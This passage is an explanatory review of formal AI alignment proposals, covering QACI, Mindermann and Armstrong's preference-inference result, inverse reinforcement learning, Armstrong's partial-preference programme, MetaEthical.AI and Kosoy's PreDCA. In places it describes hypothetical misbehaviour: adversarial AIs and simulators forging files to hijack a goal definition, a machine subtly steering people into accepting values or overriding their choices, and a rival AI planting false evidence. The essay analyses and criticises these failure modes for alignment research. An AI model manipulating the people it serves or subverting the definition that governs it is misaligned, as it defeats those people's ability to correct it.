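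Leake hopes that the misplaced files will act as random noise and that the correct ones will outweigh them. Suppose that correct locations have 1 per cent of the total weight, and that the woman gives one plan a score of 0.9 and another 0.1. The correct locations then put her preferred plan ahead by 0.008. That plan wins unless the remaining 99 per cent score the other plan higher by more than about 0.008 on average. Completely random scoring functions might cancel out closely enough to stay below that threshold. But simple functions have more weight, and a bias shared by many of them, such as one towards short commands, could decide the result.

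### Forged files

Interference from an adversary doesn't cancel out. Leake mainly suspects alien superintelligences and AIs that people build later, including any that result from QACI itself. An AI that knew about the definition could fill space with signed replies that serve its own goals. The simulators in the malign prior argument could do the same from another universe.

The main defence against this is Loc's preference for the earliest match, since the woman's reply comes within a week and the AI's forgeries come later. But Loc chooses the earliest match separately for each pair of programs. If a forger uses a format that some simpler decoder can read, and that decoder can't read the woman's disk, that decoder's earliest match is a forgery. The forgery loses only about 31 bits of weight (a factor of 52,000²) by arriving after a thousand years instead of a week. Since each bit of program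 length counts double, a pair of programs 16 bits shorter makes up the difference. The simulators in the earlier example saved 250 bits by putting a file at an easily described place.

Quantum physics may make the question file easy to forge. Aliens who generate a gigabyte of quantum noise get the woman's exact file in one branch out of 2^8,000,000,000. If her own computer used quantum noise, it also produced this file in only one branch out of 2^8,000,000,000, so the aliens lose no weight relative to her by having to guess. The observation files should make forgery harder, because noise is far less likely than a civilisation to produce Wikipedia. Simulators could still reproduce those files by running a copy of our history. Leake lists this kind of forgery as an open problem. One idea is to let the AI treat the whole internet as its observation and fetch pages as needed, but a character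 in the dialogue thinks the security risks probably rule it out.

Leake and Persson also consider replacing the simple average with Rose, a bargaining rule by a writer known as Diffractor, which is meant to limit how much one scoring function can gain by threatening others. Even if Rose works, a forger who has most of the weight may not need threats. Leake also hopes that the hypothetical researchers will devise a decision theory that solves the problem, but they can contribute one only if the definition selects their replies and not the forger's.

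Somebody could also launch a dangerous AI during one of the imagined weeks, since the rest of the world carries on while the woman works. If the chance is one in a million per week, about 5 per cent of 52,000-week chains will include at least one launch. Extra copies of the woman are a weak defence, because an AI that takes over her computer could sign a reply that looks exactly like hers. Leake lists this as another open problem. The existing countermeasures help against accidents and against careless forgers later in our own world, but they don't seem strong enough to stop simulators who design their files around the definition.

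### An impossible message

Even when the definition finds the right woman, she can tell that something is wrong. A random file would start with the 32 characters of "return a good scoring of actions" about once in 10^77 attempts, and in her file a gigabyte of zeros follows them. She knows how QACI works, so she may conclude that she exists only in a counterfactual. She may also suspect a prank or a software fault and spend the week investigating that.

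A character in Leake's dialogue worries that the discovery could drive her mad. Another replies that someone in her position should try to affect the more real world that is imagining her, usually best by cooperating with its project. The second character is confident that she could do this herself. Choosing someone with that attitude would help, but nobody can test in advance how she will react once she really believes it. Occasional test messages would make a readable file less alarming, but she might then put less effort into any message she took for a test.

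She may also worry about what happens to her at the end of the week. If the AI works out her replies by simulating her in detail, each simulated version of her could be a conscious person whose life stops when the reply is done. The AI could save these versions, or compute them again later, and let them live on, but this depends on its goal turning out well. An AI that only makes rough estimates of her replies would avoid the problem, but its estimates would be less certain to be right.

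### What became of QACI

Some critics rejected the whole approach. One argued that a safety plan needs a very good reason to believe it has no flaws, and that inventing clever schemes doesn't supply one. Another answered that a community that dismisses every clever scheme without finding the flaw will never find one that works. Both points seem fair, but QACI doesn't yet meet the first critic's standard, because Leake's own list includes unsolved problems.

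Leake had no formal education in mathematics and took on the formalisation because hardly anyone else was doing it. The work became the main project of Orthogonal, a non-profit based in Europe, which expected "significant progress on ambitious alignment" within "months to years". *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* names Leake and Persson as the people working on QACI and estimates the staff at one to ten. It lists $55,000 in publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024, and one piece of work from 2024, *Epistemic states as a potential benign prior*. That title suggests the malign prior argument was still a concern. The review found no critiques, although forum commenters had raised several of the objections above.

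In *Orthogonal*, a donation page that was online in March 2026, Leake still calls QACI the group's "foremost agenda". The text repeats the founding announcement, so it doesn't show whether anyone was still developing the mathematics.

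## Reading preferences from a model of a person

Christiano's 2012 proposal and QACI both rely on the woman to state what she values. A more direct method would calculate her values from a finished model of her, without asking her anything. Suppose the earlier steps have gone perfectly and the model gives her policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. Does that policy determine what she wants?

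It doesn't, as Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. People often fail to do what is best by their own values, so a policy mixes what someone wants with how well they pursue it. The paper represents the wants by a reward function R, which gives each action in each situation a number from -1 to 1. It represents the pursuit by a planner p, which takes in a reward function and returns a policy. All of the woman's skill, biases and blunders belong to the planner. A pair (p, R) fits her policy π if

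p(R) = π.

### Five explanations of a lunch

Suppose the woman's canteen offers cake or fruit. When the cake is on display she takes cake, and when it is in the cupboard she takes fruit. Her friends would say that she prefers fruit but gives in when she sees cake. Their explanation fits her policy, and so do four others:

| Explanation | Planner | Rewards, cake on display | Rewards, cake in cupboard |
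|---|---|---|---|
| Her friends' | Take the higher reward, but always take cake if it is on display | Fruit 1, cake 0 | Fruit 1, cake 0 |
| Perfect planner | Take the higher reward | Fruit 0, cake 1 | Fruit 1, cake 0 |
| Indifferent planner | Take cake if it is on display and fruit if not, whatever the rewards | Fruit 0, cake 0 | Fruit 0, cake 0 |
| Reversed planner | Take the lower reward | Fruit 0, cake -1 | Fruit -1, cake 0 |
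| Her friends', reversed | Take the lower reward, but always take cake if it is on display | Fruit -1, cake 0 | Fruit -1, cake 0 |

All five explanations predict the same lunches forever, but a machine that maximised the reward would treat her differently under each one. It would bring her fruit every day under her friends' explanation, whatever she would have chosen anyway under the perfect planner's, and the opposite of what she would have chosen under the reversed planner's. Under the indifferent planner's, it would have no reason to do anything for her, and under the last explanation, it would keep fruit away from her.

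Mindermann and Armstrong's first result is that every policy has this problem. For any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores its input and always returns π fits every reward function. Watching her in more situations can't help, since the argument already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in all of them.

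A wrong guess can be very harmful. A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever a machine does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall. If the worst possible shortfall is 100 points, every plan falls at least 50 points short under some reward function, and nothing in the woman's behaviour rules that function out.

### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't settle it

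The second result is that we can't identify the true pair by favouring the shortest description, as Solomonoff induction does when choosing among programs.

Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy, and the instruction to do so is short. So no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The three middle rows of the table come close to this minimum, because a program can build each of them from π with a few extra instructions:

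- For the indifferent planner, add "ignore the reward and follow π", with a reward of zero everywhere.
- For the perfect planner, add "take the action with the highest reward", with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
- For the reversed planner, use the same two instructions with the signs changed.

If the model of the woman takes four million bits and the extra instructions take 100 (an invented figure), each of these pairs takes about 4,000,100 bits. The result assumes a reasonable programming language. Penalizing running time doesn't help much either, because the indifferent planner takes hardly any longer to run than the policy.

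The friends' explanation also has a reversed version of almost the same length, in which every reward has its sign flipped and the planner seeks low rewards instead of high ones. The two planners are about equally easy to write, and so are the two lists of rewards. So even if favoring simpler explanations led to a sensible account of her, it would hardly distinguish what she wants most from what she wants least.

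Mindermann and Armstrong argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account is much longer than the other three. A full description of the woman's biases would have to specify how far her decision falls short of the best one in every situation, whereas for the perfect planner the shortfall is always zero. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible account has to contain facts like this about one particular woman.

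One critic replied that this shows only that the sensible pair is long, but the argument needs it to be longer than the shortest program for her policy. Perhaps she acts as she does because her brain contains something like wants and something like a procedure for pursuing them. The shortest program for her behaviour might then contain both, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they must include that program and add to it. The critic also thought the argument proved too much. Any history of the universe fits a theory with empty starting conditions and the law "then all this happens", but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

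Armstrong answered that the sensible pair yields both the policy and a complicated table of biases. The pair must therefore be longer than the policy alone, unless some short program can compute the biases from the policy, and nobody has found one. The critic's hypothesis remains possible, but even with a short program in two parts, someone would still have to say which part was the reward and what sign it had.

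The comparison with physics fails at the same point. Physicists who could predict the result of every possible experiment would have finished most of their work, and could choose between equivalent theories by taste. But predicting everything the woman would ever do doesn't settle what she values, because two explanations that make the same predictions may lead a machine to do opposite things.

### What behaviour reveals if the planner is known

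Economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences from behaviour all the time. They can do this because they assume a planner. A common assumption is that people choose better options more often, with

probability of an option ∝ exp(β × its value),

where β measures how reliably they choose well. If β is 1 and the woman picks tea over coffee 73 per cent of the time, tea is worth about one unit more to her. If she picks it 88 per cent of the time, it is worth about two.

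Reading preferences from a model of people's choices can work very well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences that researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Another group estimated what Danish drivers want from cars and used the results to predict the effects of tax rates that Denmark had never tried.

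Even with a known planner, behaviour in one environment leaves many reward functions open. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard theorem. Give each situation s an arbitrary number Φ(s), and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β · (the average of Φ over the next situation).

Here β is a discount on future rewards, not the β for reliability. The new reward function produces exactly the same behaviour as the old one, so no amount of data can distinguish them. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains why: choices depend only on differences in value between the options available at the time, and the change shifts all of those values equally. Researchers can pick out one function by convention, but her behaviour doesn't determine which convention to use. *Fast Rates for Inverse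 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to much more general environments, where the rewards in situations that never arise are also undetermined.

Suppose the discount is 0.9, and Φ is 10 at the woman's office and 0 at home. The altered reward subtracts 9 when she sets off for the office and adds 10 when she leaves it. The 10 comes a step later, so it is discounted to 9 and the round trip adds nothing. Her behavior looks the same whether she is neutral about the office or hates going and loves leaving. But if a rail strike makes half of her attempts to get there fail, the altered reward subtracts 9 every time and adds the discounted 9 only half the time, an expected loss of 4.5. The two functions now lead to different choices, and a machine that remakes the world would change her circumstances far more than a rail strike does.

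A perfect model of the woman would largely remove this ambiguity, because it also shows what she would do during a strike. Mindermann and Armstrong note that an observer who sees someone act optimally in every possible environment can work out that person's rewards, apart from the choice of zero and scale. But this works only if the person acts optimally or the observer already understands their errors.

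Someone who makes no mistakes reveals less about their preferences than someone who makes some. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who watches a person still learning what they like. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn at most which action is best, and can do that by copying the person's latest choice. If the person instead makes errors according to the exponential formula, and their estimates of the rewards become accurate, the observer can recover the rewards, given β and a fixed total for the rewards, because how often the person picks each worse option shows how much worse it is.

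Much of what the observer infers therefore comes from the assumption about errors. If the real β is 2 instead of 1, choosing tea 73 per cent of the time implies a difference in value half as large. An observer who applies the formula to the canteen will conclude that displaying a cake makes the woman value it enormously, because she takes it every time.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for choices between pairs of options, which companies use to train chatbots. It models the log-odds of choosing option i over option j as

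attention × (value of i − value of j) + default.

The default is whatever pulls someone towards an option regardless of its value, such as its place at the top of a list. The odds for a 73 per cent choice are about e to 1, so their logarithm is about 1. With full attention, i is worth one unit more than the other option if there is no default, and one unit less if the default is 2. With no attention, the default is 1 and the values could be anything. More choices of the same kind, a larger model or a prior over rewards don't help identify the values unless something else separates them from attention and defaults.

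An experimenter could put the options in random order and measure how much more often the woman picks an option when it's at the top. This is a good method, but it requires the further assumption that moving an option up the list doesn't change how much she values it. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption, but her choices alone couldn't have shown that it's true.

### Normative assumptions

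Mindermann and Armstrong call assumptions about which reward functions are likely, or what counts as reasonably rational behaviour, normative. Observation alone can't establish them. People constantly judge each other's wants and weaknesses and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions. That makes the judgements feel simple, though they may be very hard to write as a program. People also disagree sometimes. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

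Further evidence can come from how the woman reaches her decisions. In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong describe Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and must call or fold against Bob, who is betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call. We can tell them apart by her reasoning, because one algorithm estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are above half, while the other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are below half.

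This helps only if an observer can tell which part of Alice's brain represents the cards and which represents Bob. It also requires the normative assumption that Alice wants the quantity her reasoning aims at. That assumption seems good, and it is another reason to prefer brain measurements to transcripts.

Finding the right reward wouldn't make it safe to maximise. If the woman's reward is 1 for fruit and 0 for cake, a machine can raise her total by taking the choice away from her. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that a machine maximising an irrational person's reward function can increase the reward by overriding that person, unless the function includes a wish to make one's own decisions.

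### Building a utility function from partial preferences

Armstrong later proposed a programme for supplying the missing assumptions. Its basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison within a person's mental model of the world between two situations that differ in one respect. Examples are "I wish I were rich" and not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging. Counting these as the person's preferences is a normative assumption, and Armstrong acknowledges that it is a choice that no fact about the universe requires.

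The programme applies to one person at about one moment. Few of a person's partial preferences are active at any time, so the programme also counts those that a hypothetical question would bring out. The questions have to be short and ordinary, because a long or strange one could create a new preference. Researchers would look for what a mental symbol such as "rich" refers to by finding the features of the world that its activity predicts.

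The next step is to group similar preferences, extend each group to cover all possible worlds, put the groups on a common scale and add them up. Preferences about preferences adjust the weights. Suppose the woman's wish to give money away has a weight of 2 and her wish to save has a weight of 3. If her wish to be more generous doubles the first weight, giving outweighs saving by 4 to 3. Other preferences govern the method itself, such as a philosopher's wish for simple principles to count for more. Preferences about extreme situations get less weight, since people understand those situations poorly.

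Armstrong wants to build a utility function for a person because he expects a machine's goals to be more stable in that form. He doesn't claim that people have utility functions, and he aims for an adequate result rather than an elegant one. He estimated a chance of 10 per cent or more that this approach would lead to safe AI.

Extending the preferences to all possible worlds looks like the weakest step. Armstrong at first thought standard machine learning could do it. One reader objected that he values positive conscious experiences but can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one, so he doesn't know how to extend this preference to every world. Armstrong agreed that standard methods couldn't do this, and said the difficulty lay in the earlier step of working out what mental symbols mean. It is no easier to solve there, because the woman's idea of a conscious being comes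 from people and animals, and a definition of her values has to cover whatever else a machine might build.

A second worry is how she will react to the result. Armstrong suggested that people would tend to reject any list of values a machine gave them, so the machine might have to steer them subtly towards accepting their synthesised values. A reader asked why the machine shouldn't let them object and change the list, and warned that they would trust it even less if they discovered the manipulation. The reader seems to be right, and a person's refusal is also evidence about what they value.

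### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI reads values from the brain's workings instead of from behaviour alone. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) introduces it as a complete goal for a machine, which Ku wrote as a program in setlX, a language based on set theory. The program assumes unlimited computing power and a full causal model of the world, including the brains in it. Since it receives the right brains as inputs, it doesn't have to find the woman. It then works roughly as follows:

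1. Consider how her brain would respond to every possible input, and look for decision algorithms whose steps match the brain's causal processes. These algorithms consist of beliefs and preferences.
2. Among these, favour one that gives a short description of her behaviour and is also charitable, meaning that it makes her coherent and good at pursuing her goals.
3. Work out what her beliefs and preferences are about. The simplest refer to her own sensations, and others build on these by logic and causation, as in "whatever caused this sensation".
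4. Find the standards she uses when she decides what to value or how to decide. Simulate many ways her thinking could continue, and combine the values she ends up with. Continuations that satisfy her own standards count for more, and those in which her values drift for unrelated reasons count for less.

Step 1 counts against the pairs that merely copy the policy, since nothing in her brain looks up what she would do and then rewards her for doing it. Charity counts against the reversed pairs, but it can go too far. In the canteen, the most charitable explanation is the perfect planner's, in which she truly wants cake whenever she can see it and never makes a mistake. The definition reaches her friends' explanation only if matching her brain processes outweighs charity by the right amount, which whoever writes the definition has to choose.

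Wei Dai asked Ku how the design compared with Christiano's 2012 proposal, which makes weaker assumptions about the nature of ethics. Dai wasn't convinced by Ku's stronger assumptions. Ku replied that Christiano's proposal simulates the entire person, so it keeps the person's biases along with their reasoning, and the simulated people might grow wiser, stagnate or slowly go mad. Ku thought it would be cleaner to identify good ethical reasoning precisely and extend only that.

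Dai also asked about people whose moral views depend mostly on the status games they play, some of whom want to prevent further reflection from changing those views. Ku answered that status games are one more distortion, which the method avoids by following only the correct reasoning from a person's basic standards. This works for someone whose standards favour reflection. It's less clear what happens if the wish to stop reflecting is itself one of the standards, or if the standards are too thin to settle most questions, which was part of Dai's concern. The 2012 proposal has trouble with such people too, but it doesn't need a theory that separates their reasoning from everything else in their minds.

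Another reader asked who was supposed to find the chosen algorithm a better explanation. Someone with a perfect physical model of a brain could predict everything without mentioning beliefs or desires. The same reader described a thermostat whose metal strip bends and closes a switch. Whether it "wants" to warm or cool the room depends on whether the wire runs to a heater or an air conditioner, and nothing inside the thermostat determines which. Ku thinks people differ from thermostats because people reason about the causes of their sensations, so their thoughts can refer to outside things by description. This position is respectable in philosophy but contested, and the program's output depends on it.

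Another reader noticed that the method for combining several people's values only ranked outcomes, so it couldn't compare a middling outcome with an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed and planned to have it rank gambles instead. A less exact definition might have hidden this gap. Ku knew of nothing uncomputable in the program except description length, which could be approximated, but expected the running time to be beyond astronomical. About 42 per cent of the program's procedures had automated tests.

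### Learning an alien's values

Vanessa Kosoy once planned to infer a person's utility function by finding the goal the person pursues most intelligently, according to a mathematical measure. A critic objected that nobody could check the answer. Researchers can learn from a failed prediction of what someone will do next, but no observation shows that an inferred utility function is wrong, so they would have to get all of cognitive science right at the first attempt.

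Kosoy replied with a thought experiment in which people meet an intelligent alien species, the Zerg. The Zerg have unfamiliar values and biases but cooperate fully with anyone who studies them. After thousands of brilliant people had worked on it for generations, humans would probably understand what the Zerg value. They could then do the same for a second species and a third. By then the work would resemble discovering physical laws, which Solomonoff induction already models mathematically, so a mathematical model of discovering values should be possible too. The alternative, Kosoy argued, is that nobody can understand the values of a different kind of mind even in principle, which would make it hard to see how one human could understand another.

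This is a good argument that values can be known, but it doesn't show that the method could do without normative assumptions. The human researchers would bring their own assumptions to the Zerg, such as that a creature mostly tries to get what it wants, and this one might serve them well. A formal version of their work would have to include those assumptions as well as the induction. Christiano made a related point when he replied that he had taken powerful inference for granted and that the question was what to apply it to.

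Kosoy's partial answer was to treat mistakes as the result of limited thinking and odd starting beliefs. Suppose a patient takes a homeopathic pill when there is no time to think, but would take conventional medicine after reading the results of a good trial. A single utility function that gives getting well a high utility explains both choices if the patient starts with a mistaken belief about homeopathy. The patient's choices after long thought then show which part was the mistake.

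The method would similarly resolve a dispute among the Zerg about whether blue cubes are sacred by working out what they would conclude with enough time. This comes close to having the person deliberate. The method also fits beliefs and values to the same behaviour, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. Kosoy acknowledged the risk of overfitting but hoped that the right formula would strike a balance, because outside observers find it natural to say that humans have values.

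### Whether there is a utility function to find

Christiano doubted that his own behaviour came from any fixed ranking of states of the world. A person might contain several processes with different goals. The person's preferences might also change over time, depend on which options are on offer, or conflict with their preferences about what to prefer. He expected the truth to be messier than any of these. Kosoy answered that people regret such behaviour. Someone who notices a bias in themselves usually says "that was stupid of me", which suggests they have a standard their behaviour failed to meet.

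Christiano considered a committee as a test case. If its members have different goals, what the committee wants is presumably some fair bargain between them. Kosoy showed that if the committee already acts efficiently, so that no change would help one member without hurting another, its decisions maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities. But real committees waste opportunities and contradict themselves, and Christiano couldn't see how their decisions would reveal a bargain they had never reached. If a person is at all like a committee, the method may have to predict how the person's parts would settle their differences, and the result could depend on how their discussion went.

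In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) also question whether a utility function is the right way to represent a person's values. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values as they need them, and that some values can't be measured on a common scale. Suppose the woman can't rank a career in medicine against one in music. If the two had equal utility, adding £100 to the doctor's salary would make her prefer medicine. It probably wouldn't, so giving each career a single number misdescribes her attitude. A utility function would still have to assign those numbers, and whoever wrote the definition would be supplying at least part of the ranking.

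A definition could allow for this by using a range of numbers for each outcome, or a set of utility functions, and ranking two outcomes only when all the functions agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest such representations. A machine that controlled the future would still need a rule for when the functions disagree, which might include most of the important cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to give up the goal of matching a person's preferences, except in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another. An AI assistant would instead follow standards for what a good assistant does, which the people affected would negotiate.

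A reader of Armstrong's programme took the doubt furthest. He argued that a human being is a cluster of atoms and has preferences only relative to some way of modelling that cluster. In his view, once someone has chosen the model and the procedure for learning values, there are no further "actual preferences" against which to check the result, and the most anyone can do is model people as they would want to be modelled. Armstrong preferred to say that people's preferences are real but inconsistent, and that a machine should look for a good approximation. The two views may lead to much the same work. But on either view, two careful people could start from the same perfect model of the woman and write down different utility functions, and no fact about her would show that either was mistaken.

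## Finding the agent who built the AI

Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, from 2022, begins with the AI, whereas the proposals so far begin with data about the woman or with a file that marks where she was. If the woman who built the AI and switched it on had acted differently, the AI wouldn't exist, and that gives it a way to look for her. The name stands for precursor detection, classification and assistance. The AI finds the agents who could have prevented it from existing, works out which of them is its user, infers what that user wanted before the AI started running, and pursues that.

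*Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) gives Kosoy's reason for expecting this to be easier than specifying even a small task. A standard example of a small task is to copy a strawberry exactly, cell by cell, and then do nothing else. No human has that as their only goal, so an AI can't find such a person and copy their goal. But many people have human values, and a definition can refer to one of those people.

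### Which computations the world is running

The proposal depends on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that Kosoy and Appel developed to avoid bridge rules. A hypothesis in this theory describes the whole world from outside, with the AI as one part of it. It covers both what happens physically and what every program would output. It can be wrong about the outputs, for example if a program that computes 2 + 2 outputs 5, and the theory needs these false cases for comparison.

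A program is running if the world would look different had its output been different. For example, if a robot turns left when a program prints 0 and right when it prints 1, the program is running. The test also works when the output only changes probabilities. If a warning light is green with probability 0.9 when a program outputs 1 and 0.2 when it outputs 0, then green always has a probability of at least 0.2 and red at least 0.1. These minimums add up to 0.3, and Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the program isn't running is at most this sum.

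The theory counts many things as running a computation. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) gives the example of 7 × 9. The world computes it if anyone has ever entered it in a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

"Infra-Bayesian" refers to how the AI handles uncertainty. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner has one probability distribution over possible worlds. An AI is part of the world it is trying to describe, so the true world may be too complicated for any distribution it can use. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore has a set of distributions and chooses the action with the best worst case across the set. If it knows only that the chance of rain is between 20 and 70 per cent, it packs as if the chance were 70 per cent.

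The theory treats a person as a computation too. One agent affects another if a different choice by the first would change what the second observes. The woman is a precursor of the AI if there is some policy that would have kept the AI's code from ever running, had she followed it.

One critic objected that the test finds programs whose outputs the world contains information about, whether or not anything runs them. In the critic's example, one program looks for a proof that some axioms are consistent. Another simulates a person in a room who gets an electric shock if a computer finds a contradiction in the same axioms, and reports whether the person screams. Anyone who knows the first program's output also knows the second's, so running only the search might seem to bring a person into existence. Kosoy answered that a real or simulated person involves many more computations, such as everything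 the person does before the scream, and that nothing in the world depends on these if only the search runs. This reply deals with the example, but the theory still counts a program as running whenever the world contains its full output.

### Measuring how goal-directed a program is

The world runs many computations that aren't agents, so the AI needs a way to tell which ones have goals. Kosoy's measure compares a program's policy with random policies. For a program G and a utility function U,

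g(G | U) = −log2(the chance that a random policy does at least as well by U as G's policy does).

Suppose the woman chooses between a red fruit and a non-red fruit forty times, and she always takes the red one. Let U be the number of red fruits she takes. A policy that flips a coin each time has a one in 2^40 chance, or about one in a trillion, of doing as well, so her score is 40 bits. If she had taken the non-red fruit five times, about 760,000 of the 2^40 possible sequences of choices would have done at least as well, and her score would be 20.5 bits.

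On this measure alone, a table would score very highly for the goal of being exactly the table it is. So Kosoy subtracts U's description length:

net score = g(G | U) − K(U).

If "take the red one" takes 15 bits to write, the woman's net score for it is 40 minus 15, or 25. Another utility function rewards taking the left fruit, then the left, then the right, and so on through her forty choices, and it also gets 40 bits before its length is subtracted. But if the red fruit changed sides at random, that list takes about 40 bits to write, so its net score is zero or less. The utility function with the highest net score is the best guess at the program's goal, and that score measures how much of an agent the program is.

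Telling wants from mistakes in someone's behaviour requires a further assumption, and this measure assumes that agents mostly get what they want. That gives the wrong answer in the canteen, where the woman prefers fruit but gives in whenever she sees cake. If cake is on display at ten of forty lunches, the goal "eat fruit" scores only about 10 bits, because she fails a quarter of the time. The goal "eat cake if it's on display, and fruit otherwise" scores the full 40. It takes more bits to describe, but surely not 30 more, so the AI would conclude that she wants cake whenever she can see it.

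### A utility function that copies her brain

A reader of an early summary of PreDCA suggested that the measure might select a function that gives 1 for acting exactly as the woman's brain would and 0 for anything else. If the random policies flip coins, each yes-or-no decision she makes adds a bit to this function's score, while its description length stays the same. Suppose a model of her brain takes four million bits to describe and her real values take one million. Because she makes mistakes, each decision adds only half a bit to the score of her real values. After six million decisions, both functions are at two million bits once description length is subtracted, and the copying function is ahead from then on.

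Kosoy and Appel suggest answering this by drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior, which makes short programs more likely. The woman's exact policy then has a probability of about 2^-4,000,000, however many decisions she makes. The copying function's score therefore can't exceed about four million bits, and subtracting its length leaves roughly zero. Any function with a clearly positive net score beats it.

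But a simplicity prior also makes it hard for her real values to get a high score. A short program can search every possible policy and use the one that scores best on U. Suppose this program consists of a description of U plus 1,000 bits for the search and a simple model of the world. It pursues the woman's goals at least as well as she does, and the prior gives it a probability of at least about 2^-(K(U) + 1,000). Her net score can therefore never be much above 1,000 bits, however intelligent she is. Whether her real values outscore the copying function then depends on small constants, which change with the choice of universal machine.

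Such a search would take far too long, so the obvious remedy is to use a prior that makes slow programs less likely. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) expects a later version of the measure to need such priors, which she calls frugal. Finding suitable ones is an unsolved problem in her research programme.

### From precursors to one user

An AI has a great many precursors, because the definition requires only that some policy an agent could have followed would have prevented the AI, however unlikely the agent was to follow it. Soto's examples include the woman's cat, which could have gnawed through the power cable, and distant aliens, who could have invaded Earth long ago. The woman's parents are precursors too, because they could have decided not to have children. The same is true of her earlier ancestors, of whom there are up to a million twenty generations back.

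Kosoy originally planned to sort the precursors using a rough model of a human drawn from cognitive science. If a hypothesis contained a precursor that was definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, the AI would discard the hypothesis, because that precursor would probably be a simulator. Otherwise, the AI would pick out the humans and combine their utility functions.

This rule could easily discard the correct description of the world. If there are aliens who could have invaded, that description contains a forbidden precursor. The laboratory where the woman works might cause the same problem, because a company can pursue a goal consistently enough to look like an agent, and it is not a human, an animal or an AI.

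By late 2022, Kosoy no longer thought the model from cognitive science was necessary. She had a more practical test based on how quickly an agent and the AI affect each other. The woman sits in a room with the newly started AI, reads everything it prints, and reacts in front of its camera. Within seconds, each can change what the other observes. The woman's parents, the company's board and the aliens can't do this. Any agent in a loop faster than some threshold counts as a user, and the AI discards every hypothesis that doesn't have exactly one user.

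That seems much better than trying to define a human being, because people can arrange the room to suit the definition. But Kosoy warns that if the room contains another agent, or the threshold for counting as an agent is wrong, the result could be the AI version of *The Fly*, a film in which a scientist's machine merges him with an insect.

The test also gives one person's values control over everything the AI does. A laboratory might prefer to share control among its fifty staff, but Kosoy leaves extending the method to groups "as an exercise to the reader". She speculates that the AI might arrange cooperation among everyone who could have affected its creation, so nobody would have to choose the group in advance. But including everyone brings back the problem of parents and cats, and somebody has to decide how much each of them counts.

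### Assisting the woman as she was

Once the AI has found the woman, it infers her utility function from her program as it was before the AI could affect her. The program determines what she would do in any situation, so the AI isn't limited to what she actually did. Her later opinions don't change the function, so the AI gains nothing by manipulating her. It also has no reward signal to tamper with, which is an advantage over systems that learn from feedback.

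It also means that she can't correct the function if the AI gets it wrong. A critic worried that the method would lock in the user's present quirks and biases along with her values. Kosoy doesn't consider this a meaningful concern, because if the woman wants humanity to go on developing its moral views, that wish is already part of her utility function. This reply works if the AI infers the function accurately. If the AI treats her weaknesses as wants, as in the canteen, she can't object, because of the same rule that protects her from manipulation.

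The AI can't observe the past directly, so it has to infer what the woman was like from what remains, such as photographs, messages and the things she bought. A reader of Soto's account pointed out that somebody could destroy this evidence or plant false evidence. The AI has no motive to do so, because a forged photograph doesn't change what she wanted, but a rival or an earlier AI might have one.

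The answer was that tampering leaves traces, and that a capable enough AI would reconstruct what happened. The reader asked whether anyone could put a bound on how much evidence survives, since blowing up a lot of things at once might destroy more than anyone could recover from elsewhere. Nobody offered a bound. The reply was that an AI too confused to reconstruct the past would probably be too confused to be dangerous, and people could easily turn it off. That is reasonable if the AI is confused about everything, but an AI could be wrong about one woman's private life and still understand physics and computer security well.

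### Keeping simulators out

According to the malign prior argument, the AI might come to believe it is running on simulators' computers. Under PreDCA, that is a reason to reject the hypothesis that it is. Simulators who run the AI could have decided not to run it, so they are precursors, and the original rule excludes any hypothesis with a precursor of that kind.

This works only if the AI can tell simulators from humans. A critic argued that this would require a very precise model of a human, because there are so many possible simulators that some will fit any rough model. If the simulators are our own descendants, no model of a human will exclude them.

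The later test, based on speed, handles simulators better. The critic asked whether simulators could put themselves in a faster loop with the AI than the woman is, perhaps by slowing the simulation down while they react. Suppose the threshold is one second, the woman reacts in half a second, and a simulator reacts in a tenth of a second. Both count as users, so the AI discards the hypothesis. To become the only user, the simulator would have to slow the woman's reactions to more than a second. But the AI can observe how quickly she reacts, and a simulation in which she was that slow wouldn't match its observations. If the simulator stays out of the loop, the only user is the copy of the woman, who has the same values.

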